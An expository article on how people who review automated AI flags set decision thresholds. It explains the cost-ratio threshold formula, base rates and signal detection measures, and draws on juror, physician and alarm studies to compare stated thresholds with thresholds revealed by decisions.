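# Stated and revealed decision thresholds of people who review AI flags

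## What a decision threshold is and where reviewers apply one

A decision threshold is how probable a problem must be before a person acts on it. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic whenever she thinks a bacterial infection is more likely than not has a threshold of 50%. A juror who convicts only when nearly certain has one somewhere above 90%. Most of what researchers know about such thresholds comes from studying mock jurors, physicians and people who work with alarms, but people who oversee artificial intelligence now make the same kind of decision daily. Automated systems scan conversations, images, accounts and actions, and raise a flag to signal that a case may need action. Often a person, the reviewer, then examines the case and either acts on it or dismisses it. Organisations write standards of evidence for reviewers, and reviewers can usually say how sure they need to be, but researchers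 can only tell whether they act at that level by examining their decisions.

### From score to decision

According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team trained on its usage policies. The team can ban the account, and if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may refer the case to the police. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The company gave no baseline, so an outsider can't tell what share of reviewed cases the team refers.

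A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. When it "detects" something, it has typically given a case a score between 0 and 1 and flagged it because the score was above a fixed value, the cut-off. Some designs have two cut-offs. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes one in which the machine settles cases with very low or very high scores by itself and passes only the uncertain cases in between to people.

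Somebody chooses the machine's cut-off in advance, for all cases at once, and can look it up later. The reviewer's threshold is a person's own standard and applies only to the cases the machine flags. People unfortunately call both "the threshold", although either can change without the other. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) describes a classifier that flags flawed questions for school tests. When the researchers lowered its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25, it caught 90% of the questions that deserved rejection but cleared only 42% of the sound ones. A reviewer who kept exactly the same standard would then dismiss a much larger share of the flags.

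A cut-off also determines what reviewers never see. In November 2026 OpenAI published accuracy figures for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues argue in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (2026) that organisations need such figures to decide where to set detection thresholds and when to bring in human review. They also point out that the classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61% of abuse images tagged as Black, against roughly 85% to 90% for the other racial groups reported. If reviewers see only flagged images, they cannot make up this difference by being stricter or more lenient.

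A stricter machine setting also makes false matches harder for the reviewer to catch, because it removes the easy errors and leaves the lookalikes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of which commercial face recognition systems would wrongly match, and asked how sure they were that both photographs showed the same person. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that get past only a lenient machine setting and 21% of those that get past a much stricter one.

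### Where the threshold should lie

Once somebody has decided how bad each kind of error is, the best threshold follows from a little algebra. Let p be the probability that the problem is real. Acting on a harmless case is a false positive, with cost C_FP. Dismissing a real problem is a false negative, with cost C_FN. Suppose, to keep things simple, that correct decisions cost nothing. Then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and dismissing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

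p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the optimal threshold. It depends only on the error-cost ratio (how many times worse one error is than the other), so nobody has to estimate how bad either error is on its own.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. With ten cases that each have a 10% chance of being real, acting on all of them produces about nine false positives. Dismissing all of them produces about one miss, which is as bad as the nine false positives. Above 10%, acting is the better choice.

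The best-known ratio instead treats a false positive as worse than a miss. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, credits the law professor John Kaplan with converting that maxim in 1968 into the level of certainty needed to convict. If convicting an innocent defendant is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 1), about 91%.

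The ratio is a value judgement that many people don't share. Teitcher cites surveys in which undergraduates and jury-eligible adults rated the two errors as about equally bad, which would put the threshold at 50%. Courts in Blackstone's day mostly punished convicts with death, and some scholars doubt that ten to one applies to milder penalties. Their doubt is consistent with the formula, in which a smaller C_FP gives a lower threshold. A reviewer can therefore properly have several thresholds for one case. A wrongful 24-hour suspension harms a user much less than a wrongful police referral, so other things being equal the suspension needs less evidence.

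Physicians use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer developed for medicine, in which a physician treats when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient, and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are identical if C_FN replaces B and C_FP replaces H. The medical version doesn't need to assume that correct decisions cause no loss, because B and H are already differences between outcomes.

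Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula works only if the probability and the harms are independent. When doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, the formula counts that event twice. For these cases, the researchers derive a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events it prevents. In a hypothetical example, a drug seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots. If that harm and a clot are equally bad, the drug is worth giving once the risk of a clot passes 2.5%. Something similar probably applies to flags about future violence. A reviewer needs one threshold for whether a person is planning an attack and another for whether that person will attack unless somebody intervenes.

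### What a flag is worth when problems are rare

The formula takes p as given, and a flag alone often justifies a much smaller p than one would guess. Suppose a system catches 95% of real problems, wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and scans a million conversations, of which 100 contain a real problem. It flags 95 of those 100 and 9,999 of the other 999,900. The reviewers' queue then holds 10,094 conversations, and fewer than 1% of them contain a real problem.

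That share is the positive predictive value of the flags. It is low here because the base rate (the share of cases in which the problem is real) was one in 10,000, not because the system is faulty. If one conversation in ten contained a real problem, the same system would have a positive predictive value of 91%.

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues say that a person should respond to an alarm if the expected value of responding, given the alarm's positive predictive value, exceeds the expected value of doing nothing. With a positive predictive value of 1%, a reviewer who has a 10% threshold and only the flag to go on should dismiss all 10,094 conversations. Examining the conversations raises the probability above 10% for a few of them. In the paper's experiments, participants chose the alarm's cut-off themselves. The first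 set of participants were engineering students doing a simulated factory task. Every group missed the optimum, and those who knew the predictive values came closest.

Real figures are scarce. *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives results from three companies that tested OpenAI's abuse-image classifier early. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The other two companies reported what happened after a flag. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Neither of these last two figures is a clean positive predictive value. The 72% depends both on how many flags were correct and on how sure the reviewers wanted to be before confirming one. The ban rate has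 this problem to a greater degree, since a company may want more evidence for a ban than for a confirmation.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can separate those two things. In this theory, each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence. Harmless cases give less on average than real problems, but both vary, so a plot of how often each amount occurs shows two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d'. The criterion is the amount of evidence above which the reviewer acts. Because the curves overlap, no criterion avoids both false positives and misses. Raising it reduces false positives but increases misses, and reducing both requires a larger d'.

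Researchers estimate the two from the hit rate H (the share of real problems on which the reviewer acts) and the false-positive rate F (the share of harmless cases on which the reviewer acts):

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and c is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the two peaks. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls a positive c conservative and applies the theory to language models deciding when to act.

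The criterion has an optimal position as well. Any given amount of evidence is some number of times likelier to come from a real problem than from a harmless case, and that number is its likelihood ratio. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who check AI-assisted work, gives the ratio at which acting begins to pay. With correct decisions again costing nothing, and b for the base rate, it comes to

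β* = ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FP / C_FN).

The paper describes over-reliance on AI as a criterion too lenient for the stakes.

This is the earlier threshold formula in another form, but the two behave differently when the base rate changes. The table follows a hypothetical reviewer with a d' of 2 who always applies a 10% threshold, which is optimal when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| Base rate in the queue | Likelihood ratio needed to act | Real problems acted on | Harmless cases acted on | Share of acted-on cases that are real |
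|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 98% | 54% | 65% |
| 10% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 37% |
| 1% | 11 | 42% | 1.4% | 23% |

The reviewer's threshold is 10% in every queue, but an observer who saw them act on half the harmless cases in one queue and almost none in another might well conclude that their standard had changed. The share of acted-on cases that are real, shown in the last column, can also mislead an observer about the threshold. It is above 10% in every row because it averages cases right at the threshold with many clearer ones.

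The face-matching experiment shows how easily a criterion can seem to move. From the easiest false matches to the hardest, d' fell from 1.81 to 1.24 and c fell from 0.46 to 0.18. Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as volunteers applying a less conservative criterion to the hardest pairs. That seems doubtful, because the pairs came in random order, without labels, and the researchers compared each group of false matches with the same set of true ones, so the hit rate was 67% for every group. With H fixed, c has to fall whenever F rises. The volunteers could have required the same degree of likeness for every pair, while the midpoint from which c is measured shifted.

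### Stated, revealed, official and optimal thresholds

The optimal threshold is the one the formula gives, and it depends on who judges how bad each kind of error is. The official threshold is the standard of evidence in a law, policy or instruction, and it often has no number. Criminal courts, for example, require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. According to *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and keeps its referral criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing.

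A reviewer's stated threshold is the one they report when asked, either as a percentage or as a comparison of the two errors. Their revealed threshold is the probability at which they are equally likely to act or dismiss, as inferred from their decisions. Teitcher, for example, estimates this threshold for mock jurors by fitting a curve to their verdicts and their ratings of how likely guilt was. The threshold gap is the revealed threshold minus the stated one, for the same person and the same kind of case.

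Suppose a reviewer says she acts at 70%, her decisions split evenly between acting and not acting at 45%, and her employer's view of how bad each kind of error is implies a threshold of 10%. Her threshold gap is minus 25 percentage points, which means she acts on weaker evidence than she says she needs. The gap doesn't show how accurate she is or whether her practice is unwise. She might be superb at separating real threats from jokes, while a colleague who can barely tell them apart might have no gap. If her employer is right about the errors, the threshold she uses is closer to the optimum than the one she states, and making her follow her stated threshold would make the results worse.

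Much existing research compares pairs other than stated and revealed thresholds. Djulbegovic and colleagues compare optimal thresholds with revealed ones when they write that calculated treatment thresholds have typically looked implausibly different from those seen in practice. The laboratory studies that Botzer and colleagues cite make the same comparison. In those studies, people adjust their criteria in the right direction as payoffs and base rates change, but not far enough. Neither comparison includes the standards that the doctors or participants would have stated.

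The revealed threshold also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. Suppose the 45% came from records of how often such cases turned out to be real, but the reviewer had rated those same cases at 70%. Then she acted at her stated threshold, and her mistake was overestimating the probability.

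## Asking reviewers for their threshold

A stated threshold also depends on the method used to elicit it. Researchers have asked people for a percentage, asked how well various percentages fit a phrase, asked how much worse one error is than the other, and let people set the cut-off for an alert. The same person's answers can differ by 40 percentage points. Most respondents were judges, jury-eligible adults, students and clinicians, so their answers apply to their own decisions and not to decisions about AI flags.

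### A single percentage

The simplest method, direct rating, is to ask people to state their threshold as a number. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, played a recorded homicide trial to 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and to 88 sociology students. After deliberating in groups, each person stated how likely it had to be, in chances out of ten, that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. Judges answered the same question by post. An answer of nine out of ten is a threshold of 90%.

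Judges and students averaged 89%. Jurors averaged 79%, but a quarter of them answered 60% or less and more than a third answered 100%. By the threshold formula, 100% makes sense only if freeing a guilty person does no harm. Few of those jurors can have believed that, so they presumably meant "very sure".

The jurors also barely distinguished the criminal standard from the civil one, the "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers take to mean more likely than not. Judges put the civil standard at 61% on average, while jurors put it at 77%, two points below their figure for criminal trials. The law sets one standard for all crimes, but the median juror wanted 95% for murder and 75% for petty larceny.

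Judges' answers are at least consistent across surveys. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a later survey in which judges' figures for reasonable doubt closely matched Simon's, and cites a 1982 survey in which 195 federal judges gave an average of 90.3%. These results are good evidence that judges state similar thresholds, but not that they convict at 90%.

In 2004 an appeal court in Washington, D.C. relied on such answers when it reversed a robbery finding. The finding rested on one eyewitness, who had put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, the majority cited Simon and Mahan's work and held that hardly any judge would think 80% enough. A dissenting judge called the effort to put a number on reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". The majority's claim doesn't match Simon and Mahan's table, in which 108 of the 347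 judges gave 80% or less. The majority also treated the witness's confidence in her identification as the probability that the defendant was guilty, which is a different quantity.

### Fitting percentages to a phrase

People may not have a single number in mind for "reasonable doubt." A membership function records how well each of many numbers fits the phrase. The respondent sees 21 percentages, from 0% to 100%, and rates how well each could replace the phrase, from "not at all" to "absolutely." The function's peak is the percentage that fits best, the minimum is the lowest that fits at all, and the spread is the width of the range that fits to some degree.

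*Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* (Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, 2015) used this method alongside direct rating. The 200 participants, all eligible for jury service, worked or volunteered at a British pharmaceutical company. They imagined being jurors who had just heard a judge define reasonable doubt, but they had no case to decide. Each read one of four definitions. Two came from real American jury instructions: proof that would make a reasonable person "willing to act" in life's most important affairs, and doubt that would make such a person "hesitate to act". The other two paired "proof" with "hesitate" and "doubt" with "willing", so that the researchers could separate the effect of "proof" or "doubt" from that of "willing" or "hesitate".

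The direct question repeated the key words of each definition. One group answered "How much proof would make you willing to find someone guilty of a crime?", and another said how much doubt would make them hesitate. Only the people who read the two real definitions also completed membership functions. The table gives the averages in per cent, with the spread in percentage points.

| Definition | Direct rating | Peak | Minimum | Spread |
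|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, willing to act | 89 | 95 | 41 | 59 |
| Doubt, hesitate to act | 40 | 79 | 19 | 80 |
| Proof, hesitate to act | 66 | – | – | – |
| Doubt, willing to act | 35 | – | – | – |

Dhami and colleagues conclude that the "doubt, hesitate" instruction lowers the standard of proof far below the intended 90%, and predict that it would lead to more convictions. The direct ratings don't support this very well, because that group was reporting an amount of doubt. A juror who hesitates at 10% doubt has a strict threshold of about 90%, but her correct answer is 10. Read this way, the average of 40 means a threshold of 60%, which is still lower than 89% but much less alarming than 40%. Some participants may well have reported the doubt that would stop them while others reported the proof they wanted, which would help explain why the standard deviation was 28 points in this group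 and only 8 in the "proof, willing" group.

The membership functions have the same flaw, since participants imagined each percentage in front of the word "doubt". A strict juror would hesitate at nearly every percentage on the list, so a peak of 79% doubt isn't on the same scale as a peak of 95% proof. Anyone writing a question for reviewers can avoid this by asking how probable the problem must be before the reviewers act.

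Even the clearly worded definition leaves a choice of threshold, because its readers gave 89% by direct rating, while their membership function had its peak at 95% and its minimum at 41%. The direct rating was more than twice the minimum, though the two should be close if, as the researchers suggest, direct rating yields the lowest probability that meets the standard and the peak is the one that fits it perfectly.

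The two methods probably measure different things. In an example that Dhami and colleagues use to explain membership functions, a juror feels that 90% fits "reasonable doubt" perfectly and that anything higher doesn't fit at all. This makes sense as an opinion about what the phrase means, just as 30°C might fit "warm" and 45°C might not, but it makes no sense as a threshold, because a juror who convicts at 90% would also convict at 95%.

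*On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt* (Dhami, 2008) compared direct rating, membership functions and a method based on decision theory. The three methods gave significantly different thresholds, but predicted verdicts equally well. The thresholds did not correlate, so a person who looked strict by one method did not necessarily look strict by another. *Predicting verdicts using pre-trial attitudes and standard of proof* (Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson, 2013) used a hypothetical burglary case and found that membership functions predicted verdicts better than direct ratings did. Unlike the 2008 study, the 2015 experiment found a correlation, of 0.50, between direct ratings and peaks. Some of that correlation may come from pooling the two definitions, since both measures were higher for one definition than for the other.

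### How much worse one error is

A researcher can ask how many times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, and put the answer into the threshold formula, instead of asking for a probability directly. The threshold is 67% if convicting the innocent person is twice as bad, and 33% if acquitting the guilty person is twice as bad.

The answers are usually far from Blackstone's ten to one. *Do Juries Meet Our Expectations?* (Arkes and Mellers, 2002) reports surveys in which most people wanted wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both to stay well below 10%, which seems closer to a ratio of one to one than to ten to one. According to *Error Aversions and Due Process*, only a minority of potential jurors agree with Blackstone, and a sizeable minority think false acquittals are the worse error. These views were also linked to behaviour, as people who rejected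 Blackstone's view were more willing to accept the prosecution's evidence and to convict.

A juror might sincerely say that she needs to be 90% sure, and also that the two errors are equally bad, which implies a threshold of 50%. If her verdicts show a revealed threshold of 70%, her threshold gap is minus 20 points by the first answer and plus 20 by the second. A researcher could report that she is laxer or stricter than she says, depending only on which question she was asked. Part of any gap may therefore come from inconsistency between a person's own statements. This is hard to fix with a standard correction, such as subtracting 40 points from everyone's direct rating, because Dhami found that the methods do not correlate.

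Small differences between high percentages also mean large differences in the ratio. A threshold of 90% corresponds to nine to one, 95% to nineteen to one and 99% to ninety-nine to one. A reviewer who rounds 95% down to 90% understates by more than half how bad she considers a false positive relative to a false negative.

Blackstone's maxim causes a further confusion because it compares numbers of people, while the formula uses how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a court has a d' of 2 and convicts whenever guilt is more than 91% probable. If 500 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, it frees about 280 guilty people and convicts about 8 innocent ones, or 35 to one. If 950 are guilty, the court, using the same threshold, frees about 89 guilty people and convicts about 12 innocent ones, or roughly seven to one. A juror who wants ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction has therefore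 not yet stated a threshold, because the threshold that gives this ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the court can tell the guilty from the innocent.

Reviewers asked what error rates they would tolerate may give rates that no threshold can achieve. Keeping misses and false alarms both at 5% requires a d' of about 3.3, but the volunteers who matched faces reached 1.8 on the easiest pairs. Arkes and Mellers argue that real juries probably make far more mistakes than the public would tolerate.

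The ratio also leaves out how much people value correct decisions. Suppose a juror scores both errors at minus 10, convicting a guilty person at 0 and acquitting an innocent person at plus 10. Convicting an innocent defendant is then 20 points worse than acquitting him, and acquitting a guilty defendant is 10 points worse than convicting him. Her threshold is 20 / (20 + 10), or 67%, even though she rates the errors as equal.

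### Verdicts from one half, probabilities from the other

Early jury researchers also estimated a threshold without asking anyone to state one. In an experiment that Simon and Mahan describe, students listened to a recording of a homicide trial, which ran about 40 minutes. Half gave a verdict. The other half saw no mention of guilt or innocence and marked only how likely it was that the defendant had committed the act.

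The rank-order method combines the two halves' answers. If 30% of the first half convict, the researcher ranks the second half's ratings from highest to lowest and finds the rating that cuts off the top 30%. If that rating is 80%, the researcher takes 80% as the threshold, assuming that the people who gave the highest ratings are the ones who would have convicted.

This works only if everyone has roughly the same threshold and the two halves would have convicted equally often. Simon and Mahan's later results cast doubt on the second condition. Before deliberating, 51% of jurors who gave a verdict first voted guilty, compared with 38% of those who estimated a probability first. Among students the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups had only 32 to 44 members, so each difference is only a few people, but both went the same way. If the effect is real, the rank-order method sets the threshold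 too low. With the jurors' figures, it would set the threshold at the rating that separates the top 51% from the rest, although only 38% of the people giving ratings would have convicted.

The result also describes a group. The method cannot measure any one person's threshold gap, because no individual gave both a verdict and a probability.

### Setting the cut-off of an alert

Someone who sets an alert's cut-off also states a threshold, as long as the alert alone determines what happens. This was nearly true in the two experiments by Botzer and colleagues, where a red or green signal was the only information participants had about each product. They knew what share of products was faulty and how many points they lost for each error, and they could move the cut-off after every ten products. One group was told nothing more. Another saw the predictive values of each setting, meaning how often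 a red signal would indicate a faulty product and a green signal a sound one. The third group saw detection rates, meaning how often the system would catch a faulty product and how often it would flag a sound one.

The participants were engineering students, 72 in the first experiment and 57 in the second. In the first experiment, participants who saw predictive values lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw detection rates and 11.8 for those with no extra information. The corresponding losses in the second experiment were 7.5, 9.5 and 12.8. The advantage of predictive values over no extra information was statistically significant in both experiments, but the advantage over detection rates was not.

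The experimenters recorded each cut-off as a likelihood ratio. Multiplying a group's average ratio by the odds of a fault gives the odds at the cut-off, which can be converted to the group's decision threshold. The first four rows below come from the first experiment and the other three from the second.

| Share of products faulty | Worse error | Optimal threshold | Set with predictive values | Set with detection rates |
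|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss, 2.4 times | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 15% | False alarm, 2.4 times | 71% | 55% | 36% |
| 85% | Miss, 2.4 times | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| 85% | False alarm, 2.4 times | 71% | 50% | 84% |
| 30% | False alarm, 2.4 times | 71% | 61% | 42% |
| 30% | Miss, 5.6 times | 15% | 39% | 22% |
| 85% | False alarm, 2.4 times | 71% | 53% | 80% |

In the first experiment, people who saw predictive values set a threshold of about 50% every time, as if the two errors were equally bad. This was wrong in every batch, but never by much. People who saw detection rates were within 13 points of the optimum in four of the seven batches and at least 29 points off in the other three. Their threshold rose from 21% to 72% for the same costs because more of the products were faulty. Predictive values seem to have helped people keep the same threshold when the base rate changed, but not choose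 the right one. Botzer and colleagues similarly conclude that predictive values improve settings when the optimum depends mainly on base rates and worsen them when it depends strongly on costs.

After the second experiment, participants explained how they had chosen their cut-offs. A common strategy was to aim for about 95% confidence in one kind of outcome and about 85% in another. The researchers wonder whether the 95% came from statistics courses, which all the participants had taken, although nobody mentioned this. Participants overrode between 3% and 8% of the signals in that experiment, even though they had chosen the cut-off themselves and had no other information.

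The sensitivity a person chooses for an AI tool is much weaker evidence of their threshold when they examine each case after the alert. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024), 15 of 29 participants kept an AI assistant on its highest sensitivity for most images, while 10 preferred medium. The first group did not necessarily have lower thresholds for a diagnosis, since they may just have trusted themselves to dismiss the false alarms.

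People may not know which setting works best for them, either. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected texts with two simulated spell-checkers. Both spell-checkers made the same total number of errors, but one flagged more words, so it missed fewer mistakes and raised more false alarms. Which one worked better depended on the user's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easy passages, for instance, the better editors left 30% fewer mistakes with the spell-checker that flagged more words.

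Of the 35 participants who preferred one version, not significantly more than half chose the one that had helped them more. Better spellers were no more likely to choose it, and neither were people for whom the difference in benefit was large. With 35 people, the researchers could have missed a modest tendency to choose well. They also counted both kinds of error equally, so someone who found false alarms especially annoying could sensibly have preferred the version with which they made more mistakes overall.

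In other systems, the designers choose one cut-off for everybody. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) gave eight professional sleep scorers an AI system that marks brief awakenings in overnight recordings. The researchers set its cut-off at 0.11, which maximised a score that counts missed events more heavily than false ones. A score that counts the two equally would have put the cut-off at 0.29, so by choosing the score they in effect decided how bad each error is. On two recordings for which they had built a consensus of human scorers, the system missed 3 of the consensus events and marked 137 others.

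One fixed setting seems unlikely to suit all eight experts, because the number of events each marked on those two recordings without the AI ranged from about 50 to more than 200.

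## Inferring the threshold from individual decisions

A sleep scorer who marks 200 awakenings where a colleague marks 50 may need less evidence, or may see more of it in the same recording. A researcher can't tell which from the counts alone, but can if each case also has a probability, by finding the probability at which the person switches from dismissing cases to acting on them. The probabilities may be the person's own ratings or come from an outside source such as a risk calculator. The people studied in this section are physicians making decisions about patients. The most similar to reviewers of AI flags are radiologists who read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions beside them.

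### Fitting a curve to decisions

Few people switch cleanly. A reviewer might dismiss a case she rates at 45% and act on one she rates at 35% the same afternoon. Logistic regression allows for this by fitting an S-shaped curve to her decisions. If p is the probability that the problem is real, the curve is

log(chance of acting / chance of dismissing) = α + β × p

and software finds the α and β that make the recorded decisions most likely. At the revealed threshold t she is equally likely to act or dismiss, so the ratio on the left is 1 and its logarithm is 0. That gives

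t = −α / β.

Suppose the reviewer's α is −2.4 and her β is 6. Her threshold is then 2.4 / 6, or 40%. The same two numbers determine how consistently she applies it. She acts on 14% of the cases she rates at 10% and on 86% of those she rates at 70%. If α were −24 and β were 60, her threshold would still be 40%, but she would act on only 5% of the cases she rates at 35% and on 95% of those she rates at 45%.

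Now suppose she had stated a threshold of 10%. Her decisions fit a threshold of 40%, so her threshold gap is plus 30 points. That is a large difference in how bad she considers a miss relative to a false positive. By the threshold formula, a miss is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false positive, which is 9 times as bad at her stated threshold and 1.5 times as bad at the threshold that fits her decisions.

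The estimate −α/β has a margin of error. With 100 decisions spread evenly over all probabilities, the 95% interval for this reviewer runs from roughly 31% to 49%, so the ratio could be anything from about 1 to 2.2. This range excludes a ratio of 9 but is too wide to distinguish 1.5 from 2.

A shallow curve may also mean either that the reviewer wavers around one threshold or that she applies several thresholds firmly. If half her cases concern suspensions, on which she acts at 20%, and half concern police referrals, on which she acts at 60%, a single curve fitted to all of them will put her threshold near 40%, which she uses for neither. Fitting a separate curve to each kind of action solves this problem but requires more decisions.

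### Why doubtful cases carry the information

Inverse decision theory uses the threshold formula in reverse, to infer error costs from a person's decisions. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) work out mathematically when this is possible. They assume that the person chooses between two actions, that a correct decision is always better than an error, and that the person minimises expected cost. They also assume that both the person and the researcher know the probability of the problem given the evidence in each case.

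Under these assumptions, the values a person places on errors and correct decisions affect their choices only through the threshold, c. A researcher can therefore recover c but not the separate values behind it. The juror in the previous section who rated both errors as equally bad, but placed a high value on acquitting the innocent, had a threshold of 67%. She would give the same verdicts as a juror who thinks a wrongful conviction is twice as bad as a wrongful acquittal and places no extra value on correct verdicts.

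Decisions in clear cases give no information about c. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine that traveller, whether they care most about public health or about freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will decide differently. When every case has a probability of either 0 or 100%, any threshold in between produces the same decisions, so observing more decisions does not help to infer c.

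If a person never wavers, their threshold must lie between the highest probability they dismissed and the lowest on which they acted. A researcher therefore needs a case close to the threshold on each side, and the number of decisions required grows in proportion to 1 / (p_c × ε), where p_c is the density of cases around the threshold and ε is the error the researcher can tolerate. If cases are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, 72 decisions give a 95% chance of locating the threshold to within five points. The same precision takes 736 decisions if cases near the threshold are a tenth as common. When the person wavers, halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

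How much decisions on AI flags reveal about a reviewer's threshold depends on which cases the system sends for review. If it handles the clear cases automatically and passes on only the uncertain ones, nearly every decision may be informative. In a queue where most flags have a less than 1% chance of being correct, a reviewer with a 10% threshold could dismiss thousands of cases without showing whether her threshold is 10% or 40%.

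People rarely minimise expected loss perfectly, and Laidlaw and Russell analyse one way they fall short. For example, an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat for a heart attack might ignore some of the information in the patient's record. The decisions still identify c exactly if the doctor picks the best of the decision rules they consider and the researcher knows which rules those are. Under a further mathematical condition, this holds even if the researcher knows only a family of possible sets of rules.

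Even this imperfect doctor is assumed to apply the right costs to whatever she looks at. Laidlaw and Russell treat c as the person's preference, and argue that observing decisions may be more reliable than asking, because people find it hard to compare errors in the abstract. A reviewer who says 10% and acts at 40% may have misdescribed what she wants, or she may want 10% and fail to apply it. The mathematics can't be used to distinguish these cases because it assumes the second never happens.

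### Physicians who never gave a probability

Doctors are poor at putting numbers on a patient's risk, and many dislike doing it. Boland and Lehmann avoided this problem in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (2010) by taking the probabilities from a published risk calculator. They recruited 58 members of the American Glaucoma Society and showed each one 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma. The doctors saw each patient's sex and six known risk factors, but not the calculated risk of glaucoma within five years. They rated how likely they were to recommend treatment on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes".

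Boland and Lehmann merged the seven answers into no, unsure and yes, and fitted an ordinal regression to each doctor's answers. This is a logistic regression for ordered categories, with one slope β and two intercepts: α_U for answering at least "unsure", and α_Y for answering "yes". They defined the threshold as the risk at which the doctor is equally likely to say yes or no. Setting those two chances equal gives

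t = −(α_U + α_Y) / (2β)

which is the earlier formula with the average of the two intercepts in place of α.

Two of the doctors treated everyone whose eye pressure exceeded a fixed level, so Boland and Lehmann left them out. The other 56 had an average threshold of 23%, and the most common values lay between 10% and 20%. Experts had suggested a threshold of 15%, and a formal decision analysis had produced one of 10%. The doctors varied so much that some would have treated nearly all the simulated patients and others almost none.

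The average is probably a little too high. Three doctors never recommended treatment, so their answers contained no switching point. Boland and Lehmann assigned each of them a threshold halfway between the highest risk in the set and 100%, which is always above 50%. Without these three, the average falls to about 21% or less. The high thresholds of some other doctors are probably imprecise too, because the average simulated patient had a risk of 13.8% and few had risks far above that.

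A bigger difficulty for measuring threshold gaps is that these thresholds are based on the calculator's risk estimates, not the doctor's. A doctor who states a threshold of 20% and follows it, but believes every patient's risk is twice what the calculator gives, will appear to have a threshold of 10%. This is plausible, since 31 of the 58 doctors never used a risk calculator in their practice. The calculator is also only a rough guide. Given one patient who develops glaucoma and one who doesn't, it assigns the higher risk to the patient who develops it only about 70% of the time.

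The method is still good for comparing doctors with each other, or the same doctors before and after a change, as Boland and Lehmann propose. Using it on AI flags would require a trustworthy probability that each flag is real, from a source other than the reviewer. The classifier's score could serve if someone had checked how often flags with each score turned out to be real.

### Starting from hits and false positives

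Sometimes a researcher knows which cases were real but has no probability for any of them, as when an organisation slips test cases into a queue. The hit rate H and the false-positive rate F then give d' and the criterion c by the signal detection formulas set out earlier. (This c is the criterion, unrelated to the c of inverse decision theory.) Two more steps turn the criterion into a decision threshold:

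likelihood ratio at the criterion = exp(d' × c)

odds at the threshold = likelihood ratio × b / (1 − b)

where b is the base rate. Suppose a reviewer acts on 70% of the real problems and 10% of the harmless cases. Her d' is 1.81 and her criterion is 0.38, so she acts once the evidence is about twice as likely to come from a real problem as from a harmless case. If 20% of the cases are real, her threshold is 33%. If 2% are real, it is 4%.

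The choice between those two figures matters when real cases are more common in the test than in the reviewer's usual queue. Suppose 20% of test cases are real, compared with 2% in her queue. If nobody told her about the difference, she presumably requires the amount of evidence she has learnt to require in her queue, and 4% better describes her standard. If she knew, 33% is better. The rates alone can't show which figure to use, because they reflect how much evidence she requires but not what she believes about the base rate.

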